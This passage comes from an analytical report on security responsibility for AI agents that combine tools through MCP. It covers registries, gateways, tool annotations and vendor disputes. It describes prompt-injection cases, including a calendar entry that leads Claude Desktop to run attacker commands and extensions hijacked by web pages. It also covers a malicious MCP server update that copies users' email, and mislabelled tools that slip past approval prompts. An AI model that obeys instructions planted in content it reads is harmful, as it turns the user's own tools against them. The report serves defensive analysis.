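The last three rows, which determine the combination, are the same in both columns. A company that moves to a hosted agent no longer runs it but still has to decide what the agent may combine. The company also sees less of what the agent does and depends on the provider for some of the records an audit needs. Mixed arrangements are also common. If a hosted agent calls a connector inside the deployer's network, OpenAI considers the deployer responsible for managing the connector.

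The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, spreads the duties more widely. Its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, calls agent security a shared responsibility. Model developers assess the general risks of likely uses and work on defenses against prompt injection. Deployers isolate their agents, limit access to what the work requires and watch for unusual behavior. Users decide how much permission to grant. Outside parties that agents deal with, such as merchants, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

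The brief also defines tool providers but gives them no security task. This omission is strange, because the brief warns that agents may inherit weaknesses from their tools that the AI developer doesn't know about. It offers a partial answer in two measures that check each tool by itself. Some developers run directories of vetted tools, and anything from outside a directory can go through a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before it gets real data.

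The brief describes a proposal to keep any one agent from having all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". An email agent, for instance, might read messages only from trusted senders, or write only to approved recipients. The Frontier Model Forum leaves deployers to weigh the added security against the loss of usefulness, so the deployer still decides on the combination under this more even division of duties.

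### Reviewing, registering and pinning tools

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* gives more detailed instructions for the registry. It recommends an entry for each tool that lists its approved version, required permissions, data classification, security review date and approval expiry date. Pinning restricts agents to the reviewed version. When an approval expires, software removes the tool from the agents that use it. Remote MCP servers get a stricter review because they connect the agent to systems outside the deployer's direct control.

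A registry does little good if agents can ignore it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* describes five levels of maturity. At level two, a company has a shared list of tools but relies on reviewers' discipline to enforce it. At level four, a gateway checks every call against a policy and refuses any call without explicit permission.

Buying a gateway doesn't get a company to the fourth level. AWS notes that a tool added to its gateway product is immediately available to any agent that can reach the gateway, unless the customer adds a separate policy. A company could therefore review forty tools carefully, add them all to the gateway, and give every agent that can reach it the combination of all forty.

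Withdrawing a tool can also be slow. On developers' computers, the application that runs the agent typically fetches the list of approved servers every 24 hours and shuts down any server no longer on it. A withdrawal might take most of a day to reach everyone, so a deployer would want a faster way to block a dangerous tool.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* adds a quarterly review of permissions, and human approval for actions such as sending email, changing a database or moving money. If the approver doesn't respond in time, the request should go to someone else so that the delay doesn't block legitimate work.

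These are good controls, but none of the nine steps in the registry guidance includes testing two tools together. The data classifications would help a reviewer find the risky pairs, but no step requires this. A company could complete all nine steps and still give one agent both the file reader and the web client.

Allowlists have the same limitation. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a feature that lets a company approve or block MCP servers for all its developers. The lists identify a server by its web address, the exact command that starts it, or its name. GitHub warns that matching by name is not a security control because users can rename servers. If the configuration is faulty, the software blocks the server. Such a list can allow server A and server B, but it cannot express that an agent may use either one but not both.

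### Who approves tools inside companies

Several companies have described how they handle this internally. Most let teams across the company build or expose tools, while a central group controls approval or runs the shared platform. Some sell the products they describe, and all present the results as a success, so their accounts are better evidence of how companies divide the work than of how well that division prevents harm.

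At the network company Cloudflare, an AI governance team approves each request to expose an internal resource to agents, according to the company's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026). The employee who made the request then copies a template and writes the tool definitions. A separate central team runs the platform, which logs calls and blocks write actions by default. Administrators have some control over combinations because they can offer different tools to different departments, such as read-only access to the code repository for finance and fuller access for engineers.

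Even so, connecting just four of Cloudflare's internal servers gave an agent 52 tools. In one of the company's own examples, an agent finds a ticket in a project tracker, reads a document from Google Drive and copies the document's text into the ticket. Everyone who can open the ticket can then read the text. Approving the tracker and the document store separately doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. Cloudflare's administrators can write rules that keep data such as personal details away from particular servers, but those rules would help only if the software recognizes what is in the document.

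Microsoft's internal process is stricter. The owner of an MCP server declares what it does, what data it touches, how callers log in and where it runs. Microsoft publishes the server to its staff only after security, privacy and responsible AI reviews. When an agent connects, software compares the tool descriptions with the approved ones, and any change blocks the call and triggers a new review. Complete logging and automatic detection of unknown servers are still goals. Each review covers one server, and Microsoft says it plans to keep approvals explicit "even across multi-tool chains".

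Microsoft also deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves and requires teams to confirm that they are still accountable for the agents they own, according to its *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. Without such rules, an inventory would gradually list more former employees as owners.

Microsoft's customers have to set up their own security review process. In training material on its Agent 365 service, Microsoft warns that servers enter an organization in three ways: Microsoft adds them to a catalog, outside software companies publish them, or in-house teams build them. None of these requires a security review by default.

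Uber gives more of the decision to the teams that run its internal services. It has over 10,000 such services, and a central gateway uses a language model to turn their interfaces into tool descriptions. Each service's owner decides which tools to expose, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, which reports on a talk by two Uber managers. Every change goes through a security scan, and servers from outside vendors face stricter checks than internal ones. The payments company Block went further. In April 2025 it wrote that its own engineers had built every MCP server it used internally (Block 2025). This avoids relying on vendors' servers, but few companies could afford to do the same for every product they use.

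Central approval creates a backlog because teams can now build tools faster than anyone can review them. In the talk *Gateways are All You Need*, Sampath (2026), an Anthropic engineer who works on business customers' MCP systems, describes security teams with growing queues and companies with only a handful of usable tools. Sampath proposes that the security team approve a shared platform once and let other teams build on it. A legal department could then own a contract-review tool and decide what it flags and when it escalates, while the platform handles logins and permissions. Sampath reports that this has increased the use of MCP, but gives no figures.

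Approving only the platform would shorten the approval queue, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice, because a new tool could join existing combinations without anyone reviewing the result. AWS's *Governing AI Assets at Scale with MCP Gateway and Registry* describes a compromise in which central IT keeps the approved list and each line of business publishes its own tools.

Of these companies, only Sierra, which builds AI agents for other businesses, describes a rule specifically about what a session may combine. Its employees' agents reach 45 services through one gateway. Its engineers worried that an agent trying to be helpful might read one customer's internal procedures and reuse them for another customer. Permissions alone wouldn't prevent this, because an employee who works with both customers may be allowed to read both sets of procedures.

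The gateway therefore labels what the tools return. Ordinary software lists the customers the data might be about, a fast model narrows the list, and a slower model assigns the customer and the sensitivity. The gateway then blocks a session that tries to access sensitive data about more than one customer. This resembles the session taint in the Microsoft proposal, but it tracks whose data the agent has read as well as how sensitive the data is. The models still make mistakes, and some work legitimately involves several customers, so employees can approve an exception themselves in a separate step that the gateway logs.

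According to Sierra, this system gave the legal and compliance teams the confidence to open the gateway to the whole company. persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026), by one of the two engineers who nominally owned the project, dates the official approval to the third week, right after they built it. By the eleventh week there were 32 services, including some the engineers had never used and couldn't test properly. They began appointing "service owners" who understood each product. By July, nearly two-thirds of the code changes came from people other than the two engineers.

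The engineers still stepped in on sensitive requests. When someone wanted agents to analyze how customers use one of Sierra's features, the engineers built a tool that returns summaries, so the agents never get the raw data.

Sierra's rule supports the case for deployer ownership. The makers of Slack or a data warehouse couldn't have written it, because they don't know who Sierra's customers are or which documents concern them. But Sierra is an AI company, and it could assign about one and a half engineers to the gateway. A hospital or a small manufacturer also needs rules for its own data, but may have nobody who could build a gateway like it.

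### What deployers cannot inspect

The main objection to this view is that deployers would answer for systems they cannot examine. A company that connects a vendor's remote server sees the tool's description, what the agent sends and what comes back, but not the code or where the vendor passes the data next. Pinning doesn't solve this, since the vendor runs the software and could change how it behaves without changing the description. OpenAI acknowledges that parts of an agent's infrastructure may be opaque to the customer.

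One reply is that deployers can demand evidence. OpenAI suggests asking vendors for threat models and past security audits before connecting their tools, and finding out what evidence a hosting provider can supply. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a company with thirty employees will mostly have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Even good evidence is incomplete, because the vendor is unlikely to have tested its tool alongside the deployer's other tools.

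Limiting access is a better reply, because it doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation. A deployer may not know what a free grammar website does with text, but it can stop the agent from sending the website anything classified above Public. Sierra similarly gave its in-house agent a GitHub credential that can only read certain repositories, so the agent can't use it to change anything there, whatever instructions it picks up.

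Restricting the agent doesn't work when a tool needs sensitive data to do its job. A payroll service has to receive salaries, and if the service leaks them, no restriction on the agent would have helped. So I think the objection defeats part of the view.

A deployer can reasonably take responsibility for choosing which tools to combine, but it has much less control over flaws inside a tool that needs access to the data.

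The guidance comes from organizations that have less to do, and perhaps less to answer for, when duties fall on customers. OpenAI sells models and agents, the Frontier Model Forum represents companies that develop them, and AWS and Cloudflare sell gateways. AWS and Cloudflare can also sell products that carry out the customers' duties, and AWS recommends its own products in most of its steps.

The invoice example would be just as convincing if an association of customers had written it, because only the deployer knows what the agent is supposed to do. The case for giving the deployer some of the other jobs is weaker. When an update lets a read-only connector write, the vendor knows before anyone else and could tell every customer in advance. OpenAI's guide instead leaves each customer to watch for the change, hold back the new action and find a reviewer.

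## The view that vendors should make combinations safe by default

Customers can choose an agent's tools, but most can't change the host that connects those tools or the protocol underneath. If a host passes text from any tool to any other, a customer can remove a tool, ban the product or put a gateway in front of it, but can't add a check inside the host. Some security researchers conclude that the companies that build hosts, protocols and tools should make risky combinations safe by default and let customers loosen the settings if they need to.

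Three disputes between security firms and Anthropic show how far one large vendor accepts this view. Anthropic is at the center of all three because it created MCP and makes a widely used host, so the disputes aren't evidence that its products are less safe than other vendors'.

### A calendar entry that could run code

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for personal computers. Users can add desktop extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. In February 2026 the browser security firm LayerX reported in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that a calendar entry could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

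The set-up was like the MCP contributors' calendar demonstration, with one tool that read Google Calendar and another that could run commands. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude treated text in an event as part of the task and carried it out with the command tool. Neither tool malfunctioned, since the calendar tool returned the event and the command tool ran the command it received.

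LayerX blamed the host because extensions ran without a sandbox and with the user's full privileges, and Claude let text from a low-risk source control a high-risk tool. LayerX reported that the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and rated its severity 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws.

Those figures need some care. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, LayerX's researcher Roy Paz assigned the rating. LayerX doesn't say how many of the 10,000 users had both kinds of tool. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* argues for a score between 7.6 and 8.0, which would still make this a serious flaw. The calendar connection is off by default, and a user must separately install a command tool and then ask Claude to act on the calendar.

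LayerX asked Anthropic to fix the flaw. Anthropic declined, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks the company commits to defending against. A spokesperson added that a victim must have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts". In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), the company said users' configuration choices and their computers' existing controls define the security boundary.

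LayerX says Claude never consulted the user, while Anthropic says the user had agreed to go without prompts. Both could be true, in which case the dispute is about what the user agreed to. A user who lets the calendar tool run without prompts has agreed that Claude may read the calendar, and one who does the same for the command tool is probably thinking of commands they will ask for themselves. Neither choice covers letting a stranger's invitation determine which commands run. Approving tools one at a time therefore leaves the same gap as reviewing their security one at a time.

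The outside experts CSO Online interviewed disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta who now runs an AI company, said that agents are meant to chain actions, so enterprises should control which extensions they deploy. Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, doubted that customers could do enough. IT staff can partly limit what an application does on a desktop, but Fisher compared this to putting "ropes around the wrestling ring", which doesn't control what happens inside it. But he didn't put all the blame on Anthropic, because no common standard yet defines what an agent's tools should be allowed to do to each other.

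Paz had also tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and reported that they ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. This is some evidence that a safer default is practical. But LayerX's own head of product strategy pointed out that most rival agents run inside a browser, which already keeps them away from the computer's files, so those vendors give up less by being cautious.

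### Two official servers in one agent

The second dispute began in June 2025 and ended with a fix. Anthropic maintained an official MCP server that let agents use Git, a program that tracks changes to code. A user could restrict the server to one project folder. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that the server never checked requests against that setting and would also turn any folder on the computer into a Git project.

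An attacker who could insert instructions into content the agent read could use the Git server alone to delete files or to pull private ones into the model's context. To run code, the attacker also needed a way to write files, which Anthropic's Filesystem server and many coding programs provided. Running code, the worst outcome, was therefore possible with two official servers that a programmer might sensibly install together.

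Cyata filed its report on June 24, 2025. The next day it was marked "informative", a status that usually means no fix will follow. The researchers then looked for more direct harm, and on July 6 they sent a second report describing another flaw and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24, accepted it on September 10 and committed a fix on December 17, 176 days after the first report. According to The Hacker News, a September version fixed one of the three flaws, so users who updated promptly had partial protection sooner.

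Cyata's timeline doesn't show whether the pairing with the Filesystem server changed Anthropic's mind, because the second report also described a new flaw in the Git server.

The fix changed only the Git server, removing the tool that created Git projects and adding checks on folder paths. This was enough to close the attack route because the Git server had failed to enforce its own rules, and once it did, combining it with the Filesystem server was no longer dangerous. Cyata still advises customers to check which servers they run together.

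The flaw in creating Git projects scored 8.8 under version 3 of CVSS and 6.5 under version 4. The scoring method alone can therefore account for a gap of two points, which is relevant to the argument over LayerX's rating.

It is less clear how much anyone should have relied on the Git server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the reference servers describes them as educational examples that are not ready for production and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, called the Git server "the one developers are expected to copy". Both descriptions may be accurate, and a company that installs an official server from the protocol's creators could easily miss the policy's warning.

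### How hosts start local servers

When an MCP server runs on the same computer as the host, the host starts it with a command and exchanges text with it directly, a method known as stdio. In April 2026 OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that MCP's official software kits run whatever command an application gives them, even if the command doesn't start an MCP server.

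This dispute is about what a protocol's makers owe developers, not about combining tools, since a single careless application can create the problem. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that lets customers add MCP servers through a web form, and passes the form's text to the kit without checking it. A customer could then run commands on the company's machine. The dispute still bears on whether vendors should make combinations safe by default, because it also concerns whether shared software should be safe before anyone configures it.

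OX counted more than 150 million downloads of affected software and over 7,000 publicly reachable servers, and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. Downloads are a poor measure of danger, since one developer may download a package many times and expose nothing. OX also ran commands on six live commercial platforms, which is better evidence that the problem is real.

Ox Security asked Anthropic to change the kits. Flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists its proposals: start servers only from a declared manifest, permit only listed commands, make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" for commands with changeable parts, and have tool directories demand signed security manifests. Anthropic declined, calling the behavior "expected". LangChain and FastMCP, which make software that developers use with MCP, gave similar answers. Anthropic did revise its written guidance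 to recommend caution with this kind of connection.

Anthropic's answer has some support. This part of the kit is meant to start programs, and it can't determine which commands a developer intended. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that the flaw looks more like a failure to check input in each application than a bug in the protocol. But Curran also warned that this leaves the fix to thousands of separate products, so mistakes will persist for years. OX had marked three of the ten product flaws on its list as patched, which supports the warning.

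Flowise, a program for building AI applications, had filtered its commands, roughly as Anthropic expects developers to do, but OX got past the filter in a single step. Critics of Anthropic treat this as proof that developers can't handle this responsibility. It also counts against OX's proposal to put a simple list of permitted commands in the official kits, which might have failed in the same way. The better argument for a central fix is that the maintainers could correct a faulty list once, and every developer would get the correction with the next update.

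### Defects with an owner, pairings without one

The firms that reported these flaws sell related products. LayerX sells browser security, and Akamai has announced that it is acquiring the company. Cyata sells a system for controlling agents, and OX now offers its customers a way to detect the pattern it reported. Geordie AI, which took a milder view of the calendar case, sells agent governance, so its advice to govern combinations also suits its business. These interests probably affect the severity ratings and proposed remedies more than the facts, since CSO Online found that even Anthropic did not dispute what LayerX had demonstrated. Anthropic also has an interest, because an agent that rarely stops to ask permission is more pleasant to use.

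An earlier case helps explain why Anthropic's answers differed. Koi Security's *PromptJacking* reported in November 2025 that a malicious web page could make three Claude Desktop extensions run an attacker's code after the user asked an innocent question. According to the report, Anthropic confirmed the flaws as high severity, with a score of 8.9, and fixed them. The product and the harm to the user were the same as in the calendar case, but these extensions passed outside text into commands without cleaning it, so there was faulty code to repair.

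The calendar case had no such faulty code. Both tools worked as designed, and Anthropic could say that the user had chosen them, which left nobody to fix the problem.

Tool makers limit their responsibility in similar ways. HashiCorp makes Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns that when a user connects several servers, a malicious one can override a trusted one's tools, and it excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model from its threat model. If a customer connected Vault and a web reader to Claude Desktop, and text on a web page led the model to fetch a password, HashiCorp could blame the model and Anthropic could blame the customer's choice of tools.

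A vendor can promise to fix a defect because a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards shows when the work is finished. To make the same promise about combinations, the maker of one tool would have to guarantee that it works safely alongside thousands of tools the maker has never seen. A vendor that won't promise this isn't necessarily acting in bad faith.

That excuse is much weaker when one vendor supplies both tools. Anthropic published the Git server and the Filesystem server, and could have tested them together before anyone installed them. A single server can also contain a dangerous combination. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a GitHub server that users had given access to both their private and public code. A compromised tool could read private material and publish it without the user noticing. Narrower permissions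 would prevent that, and the server's developer has to design them because customers can't limit access more finely than the server allows.

### What a safer default could do

Geordie AI lists three ways to fix the calendar problem in the host and objects to each. Disabling chaining would remove the main reason to have an agent. Separating the tools' privileges would break legitimate work in which an agent acts on outside data. The third fix is to defend against prompt injection, but nobody has a robust way to do that.

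When Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, criticized Anthropic in CSO Online, he had a narrower fix in mind, a confirmation step between a harmless data source and a tool that runs code. The host handles both calls, so it could add this step without any details of the customer's business. It needs only two facts, that one tool returns text written by outsiders and that the other runs commands.

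Suppose an assistant makes 40 calls in a day. Six of them run commands, and two of those six come after it has read email or a calendar in the same session. A host that asked the user about every call would interrupt them 40 times. Asking only about commands would cut that to six, and asking only about commands that follow outside text would cut it to two. A programmer who wants calendar entries to start programs could turn the question off, and would at least know what they had agreed to. LayerX asks for something similar, arguing that a transfer from outside text to a command needs the user's explicit, informed consent at least once.

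The same rule would work badly for leaks. An agent that answers customers' email reads outside text and sends text out with every reply, so the host would prompt the user every time, and people would soon stop reading the prompts. A vendor can't set a default that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, just as no default could have caught the invoice agent that tried to renew a contract. Defaults work best for combinations that are dangerous for every customer because of the kinds of tools involved. Reading strangers' text and running commands is one such combination, and there may not be many others as clear.

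A sandbox would reduce the damage in the calendar case even if the confirmation step failed. But Geordie AI notes that isolating the agent protects the computer and not the services the agent can reach, such as a mailbox. Paz expected a proper fix to take weeks and require a full redesign. Lambros was less sympathetic, because Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code.

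The NSA, which has no commercial interest here, supports part of the case against vendors. Its May 2026 guidance says that MCP "falls short on key security and privacy protections". The agency also warns that the client inside the host can share information freely among servers that have no direct connection, and that these problems are not isolated and cannot be patched at one endpoint. It wants both the protocol's design and the software built on it reworked. It also tells organizations that adopt MCP to add their own controls.

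A redesign could not do everything, though. According to the November 2025 specification, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and consent and access controls are left to whoever implements it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A protocol defines the messages that programs exchange, so it could carry a label marking a tool that returns text from strangers, but it could not make a host act on it.

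### What has changed since the disputes

Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn its answer to LayerX, and it still offers one-click packages for Claude Desktop. Some of its newer products are more restrictive. Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels, runs each session in a sandbox, keeps credentials outside it and limits where the session's requests can go, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*. When the agent uses someone's personal connections in a shared channel, it sometimes asks that person to review the result before posting it. Administrators can also control which plugins their staff may use, and these plugins may bundle connections to tools. So Anthropic can build the kind of protection its critics wanted, although confining a new service is easier than restricting extensions that people already rely on.

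Responsibility for the protocol has also spread beyond Anthropic. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with Block and OpenAI. A demand that Anthropic alone repair the protocol now targets the wrong party, or at least leaves out others who share responsibility.

Model Context Protocol's official *Security Best Practices*, in a version from August 2026, requires hosts with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. It recommends a sandbox for local servers but doesn't require one. Each approval covers only one server, and the document's long list of attacks has no section on combining tools that each work properly.

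The project has kept to Anthropic's position on OX's complaint. The advice describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", and the project's security policy warns that it "is not a sandbox". Model Context Protocol leaves isolation to whoever runs a server with reduced privileges. A volunteer security group now has the isolation of local servers and changes to tools after approval on its agenda, but it leaves the hardening of particular hosts to the companies that make them.

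### What reviewers of tool directories check

Vendors can also vet tools before customers see them. Anthropic runs a directory of connectors, its name for MCP servers that Claude can use. Each new submission goes through an automatic scan and then normally appears with the label "Community". Connectors that look especially useful may get a closer review and become "Verified". The table lists some of Anthropic's checks and what each one misses when tools work together.

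| Check | What it helps to catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing must be separate tools | A tool that hides deletion behind a search function | A search tool that sends private text out in its query |
| The description must match what the tool does | Undeclared functions | Instructions in the material that the tool returns |
| Descriptions must not steer Claude to tools the user didn't request | A developer who tries to take over other tools | A stranger who does the same in a calendar entry |
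| Reviewers run each tool (Verified only) | Tools that fail or behave unexpectedly | What two working tools do together |

A calendar tool and a command tool could both pass these checks. The third check comes closest to covering combinations, but it applies to what the developer writes, and the calendar attack used text from an outsider. The published criteria don't include testing a connector alongside any other.

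The first check does help the host, because developers must mark each tool as read-only or destructive, and Claude can use the marks to decide when to ask for confirmation. Whether it asks also depends on the user's and the organization's settings.

The directory also excludes some kinds of tool entirely, including any that transfer money. This rule is blunt, but it protects combinations because an agent without a payment tool can't combine one with other tools. Users can get around the rule by adding a custom connector, which Anthropic does not review. Once connected, a Community connector has the same access to data as any other connector.

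As with any remote server, the developer can change a connector's tools after the review. Anthropic requires developers to respond promptly to security issues and may remove a listing at any time, but these measures help only after someone notices a problem.

Other directories may check much less. OX submitted a test server, built to look malicious, to 11 directories, and nine accepted it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* cites GitHub's directory, which did not accept the server, as proof that directories can screen what they list. A directory that accepts a plainly malicious tool is unlikely to catch two legitimate tools that are dangerous together.

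Anthropic reduced what it claims for its Verified label during 2026. In June, *Connector verification* said that the company had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". By December, the page described tests for quality and compatibility, and said that verification "isn't a security audit". The review may not have changed, and the newer wording may just describe it better. But a security team that accepted the checkmark in June instead of doing its own review should probably do one now.

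## Whether a tool's declared policy can be trusted

Software that merges tool policies, such as the Compositor, does not check whether each policy is accurate. If one is wrong, the Compositor's verdict will be wrong even though it merged the policies correctly.

A policy can be wrong for three reasons. The developer may make a mistake, such as forgetting that a search tool saves its queries. They may mislabel the tool for their own benefit, for example by calling it read-only so that hosts stop interrupting the user. Or the policy may have been accurate until an update changed the tool. A remedy for one problem may not address the others. Better documentation reduces mistakes but won't deter a developer who benefits from the wrong label, and a review doesn't cover later updates.

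### Annotations in the MCP specification

Most tools have no policy of the kind Schneider and colleagues propose. The closest thing in MCP is a set of optional annotations that a server can attach to each tool. Four of them describe behavior: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. None covers how sensitive the data is. A proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft in spring 2026, according to MCP's list of open proposals.

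The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol requires clients, the parts of a host that connect to servers, to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The November 2025 version applied the same caution to descriptions of tool behavior in general.

Each client decides which servers to trust. Most treat installation as the sign of trust, according to the Model Context Protocol contributors, so a user who installs a server out of curiosity has in effect vouched for its tool annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use an annotation it can't trust. The contributors answer that annotations can be one input among several, but firm guarantees have to come from something like a sandbox or network controls.

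If a tool has no annotations, the specification's default is to assume the worst, including that the tool may destroy data. This default would often apply. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run locally as packages and got 195 to start. Of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers, 58.8% had no annotations.

But few hosts act on the labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits and found that marking a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of them. Marking a tool safe can have more effect. VS Code, for example, skips its approval prompt for tools marked read-only.

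Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every host asked for approval before running any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairings between a destructive tool and a host, the tool would still run without approval because it was labelled safe. Including the destructive tools that their automatic search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Whether these labels are mistakes or self-serving, the effect on the user is the same.

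### How often descriptions are wrong

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers written in Python and compared descriptions with code for the 17,030 they could check. Most of the rest had no description. They used a language model to judge whether each description agreed with the code and, separately, whether the two conflicted, with a further query to settle disagreements between the answers. This method flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those checked, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

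The true rate of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than the checker found. Shi and colleagues reviewed 400 of its verdicts by hand. Of 200 tools it had flagged, 8 had no mismatch, and of 200 it had passed, 5 did have one. Because the checker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, its misses outnumber its false alarms across the full set. Applying both error rates to that set gives roughly 2,200 mismatched tools, or 13%, although five misses are too few for a precise estimate.

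Many of these mismatches wouldn't leak anything. The most common kind, at 35%, was a description that overstated what the code did. About a quarter were undisclosed side effects, such as changing files or sending data out. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded it to an outside service. A reviewer who relied on that description would have labeled the tool internal only, and the Compositor could then have let it run alongside a reader of Confidential files. Overstated descriptions can also be dangerous. According to one, a person would approve each order on a financial exchange, but the code submitted orders directly.

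The mismatches in the study cluster, with 183 servers accounting for 60% of them. A reviewer who finds one wrong description should therefore check that server's other tools. The study doesn't show how many mismatches were deliberate.

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 10,240 whole servers with their documentation and found that 1,393 (about 13.6%) fell below an 80% match. This count leaves out documented behavior that the code didn't implement, and Li and colleagues report no accuracy test of their method. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method, their version caught only 90 of 197 confirmed mismatches, though the original may have performed better.

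A server's popularity was a poor guide to the accuracy of its documentation. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 53% fully matched their documentation, compared with 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars, perhaps because popular servers do more. But the worst mismatches were most common among the least popular servers.

### Permissions on Android

Android has relied on developers' declarations for much longer. Each app lists the permissions it wants, such as access to contacts. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt et al., 2011) examined 940 apps and found that about a third requested more permissions than they needed. The paper attributed part of this to poor documentation, so many of the errors were probably honest mistakes.

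*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases. In 81.5% of them, the setup instructions called for more authority than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven called for full administrative rights, and 31 of those contained only operations that read or add rows. The 81.5% figure isn't directly comparable with Android's, since the study covers one kind of server and uses only three broad levels of authority. Some servers also run whatever query the model writes, and may need more authority than their source code suggests.

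Google later relied less on developers. It began reviewing apps before publication, and from 2015 Android let users refuse individual permissions while an app was running. Since 2019, Google's app store has allowed only apps with an approved use to access text messages and call logs.

An important difference from MCP is that Android enforces its permissions. An app that didn't request access to contacts couldn't read them, so a developer who requested too little would soon notice that the app didn't work. An MCP annotation restricts nothing, so a tool labelled "read-only" can still delete files, and may face fewer prompts while doing so. Tool developers therefore have a reason to understate what their tools can do, unlike Android developers, who tended to request too many permissions.

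Shi and colleagues also point out that people read Android's disclosures and could use their judgment before installing an app, while a language model reads a tool's description and acts on it, often with nobody watching. Google controlled the main Android store, whereas MCP servers come from many directories, some of which accept almost anything.

### A server that changed after people installed it

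Postmark delivers email for other companies. In September 2025 a developer unconnected with it published postmark-mcp, a copy of Postmark's own MCP server. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally, according to Koi Security, which discovered the attack. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the malicious code to that version in its entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

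People had little time to build trust in the package before its harmful update. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to September 15, and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the update to September 17. The package had 1,643 downloads in total before the developer deleted it. Nobody knows how many of those led to real use, so the number of stolen emails is uncertain.

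A correct tool policy would not have exposed this change. The server sent email both before and after the update, so "outbound" remained true, and the six parts of a policy don't include the recipient. A gateway would probably have missed the change too, because the server added the extra address after it received the agent's request. Someone comparing the code of the two versions could have found it in a minute.

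Harmless changes are much more common. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, about 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. A deployer with 40 typical servers could expect about five changed entries a month, and one or two new descriptions. But these figures cover only the registry's text, which is at most 100 characters per server. They don't show how often the tools themselves changed, and an attack like the one on postmark-mcp's users can happen without any change to that text.

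### A database tool with the wrong label

Suppose the developer of the catalog's database tool labels it Public instead of Confidential, perhaps because they tested it on a list of product prices. A sales team then asks for an agent that can query the database and post summaries to Slack. The table shows how each of the Compositor's checks would handle the request.

| Check before the session starts | Correct label: Confidential | Wrong label: Public |
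|---|---|---|
| Level of the session | Confidential | Public |
| Clearance check (default mode only) | Blocked, since Slack is Public | Passes, since both are Public |
| No outbound tools at Confidential or above | Blocked | Passes |
| Boundary protection at Deny | Blocked | Passes, since nothing is above Public |
| Result | No session | A session of up to 24 hours |

With the correct label, any one of the three checks would have blocked the request. Schneider and colleagues apply the outbound-tool check even when boundary protection is only at Restrict, so it also blocks the earlier combination of a Confidential tool and a messaging tool, which the test of Deny controls allows. But all three checks use the same label, so an error in it disables all of them.

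In clearance mode, someone might discover the mistake by accident, because a database tool mislabeled Public can no longer run with the Confidential file reader, and another team's agent may fail to start. Taint mode gives no such warning. A developer whose users mostly want to post results to Slack might also see the wrong label as an improvement.

Suppose the agent queries a salary table. The next safeguard is the database account it uses. The tool's policy still requires least privilege, and if someone has applied that properly, the account can't read salaries and the query fails.

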